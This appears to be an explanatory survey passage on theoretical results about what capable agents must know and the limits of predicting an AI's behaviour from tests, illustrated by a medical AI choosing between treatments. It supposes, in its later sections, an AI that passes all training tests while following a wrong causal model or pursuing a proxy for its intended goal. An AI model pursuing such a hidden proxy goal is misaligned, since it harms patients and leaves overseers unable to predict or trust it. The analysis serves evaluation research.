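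In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that faces many different goals in an environment that never changes. They assume that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities (the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action). They also assume that, for any goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

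The proof considers either-or goals. For example, a robot must try a stiff door 100 times and wins if its first move correctly predicts whether the door will open more than k times. If the door opens on 70% of attempts, a good agent will change its prediction when k is near 70. From such choices, an observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

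With n = 101 and an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible, the error for a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. For a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, so the agent need not have learned whether such a rare event is possible. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not learn any transition probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The observer still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

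These transition probabilities describe the effects of actions, but they do not determine the causal graph. Suppose each day's state records exercise and sleep. The probabilities give the likelihood of each combination tomorrow after each action today, but not whether tomorrow's exercise will influence tomorrow's sleep. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

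*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions further. It proves several *selection theorems*, which show that any agent that performs well on certain tasks must have a certain internal structure. Nayebi allows agents to choose partly at random and limits only their average regret, so they may do badly on some goals.

If the agent sees the whole state, we can again estimate the transition probabilities from its choices. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 2%, Nayebi's bound on the average error is about 0.05. Longer goals could lower this bound towards 0.02, but lowering it further would also require a lower average regret. The transition probabilities equal the effects of interventions only if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. Nayebi also shows that the transition probabilities generally do not determine counterfactuals.

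If part of the state is hidden, different hidden processes can lead to the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length, so low regret no longer determines the transition probabilities. But the agent's memory must still distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions in the tests.

| Result | What the agent does well | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Adapts to many shifts | Causal graph and probabilities |
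| Ceriscioli and Mohan | The same, when decisions change the environment | Causal graph, given some knowledge of the variables around the decision |
| Richens and colleagues | Pursues long goals in one visible environment | Transition probabilities |
| Nayebi, visible state | The same, but only on average | Transition probabilities |
| Nayebi, partly hidden state | Makes good predictions on average | Distinctions that the agent's memory must preserve |

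### Two agents that pass the same tests

People who test an AI system usually see it in only a few environments but want to predict what it will do in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on such predictions. They assume that the agent acts as if it chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to a causal model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

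In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient. After training, the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone normal blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each type, according to two causal models:

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training (both models) | Works with the second drug, true model | Works with the second drug, rival model |
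|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | Abnormal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Abnormal | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Abnormal | Neither | B | A |
| **Recover with A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recover with B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model would choose B in training and correctly predict the results of both treatments. With the second drug, an AI with the true model would keep choosing B, and 80% of patients would recover. An AI with the rival model would switch to A, expecting 80% to recover, but only 20% would.

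The observer can calculate how far the two treatments might differ in the AI's model. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already normal. With B, all of them recover, and with A, half of them do. The training data do not show how the other 60% would respond, so the AI could expect anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients to recover with B, and from 20% to 80% with A. The expected advantage of B therefore lies between

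0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8

The reasoning is the same as for the earlier bounds without causal assumptions, but these bounds apply to the AI's expectations, which may be wrong. Since the interval contains zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The prediction would be easier if the new conditions were more common in training. Suppose 90% of patients already had normal blood pressure, and that B cured all of them while A cured only a fifth. The AI would have to expect at least 90% to recover with B and at most 28% with A, so it would certainly choose B. In examples like this, where the treatment does not affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the training patients already had normal blood pressure.

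### What tests can establish

These bounds rely on favourable assumptions about the agent, which Bellot and colleagues also relax. Under the original assumptions, the expected advantage of B in the medical example could be as low as −0.4. If the probabilities in the AI's model can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions, the lower limit falls to about −0.55.

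The AI might also have learned to pursue something other than recovery. If its own measure of success agrees with recovery in at least 90% of recoveries, the calculation gives a lower limit of −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two relate, the limit is −1, and the training data provide no information about the AI's choice.

The same is true if the AI learns that the process controlling blood pressure has changed, but not how. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training.

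Even without a shift, an AI's behaviour cannot settle some questions about its beliefs. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair if the person would have had the same result as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour always leaves a range of width 1 for the difference the agent expects between these results, and that this range always includes zero. An observer therefore cannot establish from behaviour alone that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

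Testing the agent in more environments narrows the bounds if the agent is also grounded in those environments. In the medical example, a trial with patients who take the second drug would show how well each treatment works for them, and an AI that had learned from the trial would choose B. Knowing the causal graph can also help, for example if a measured variable accounts for all the confounding between blood pressure and recovery, and the AI's model reflects this.

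More tests of the original kind would not show how an AI will behave under new conditions, because an AI with either model would pass them all. To predict that behavior, developers need to test the AI under those conditions or determine which causal model guides its choices.
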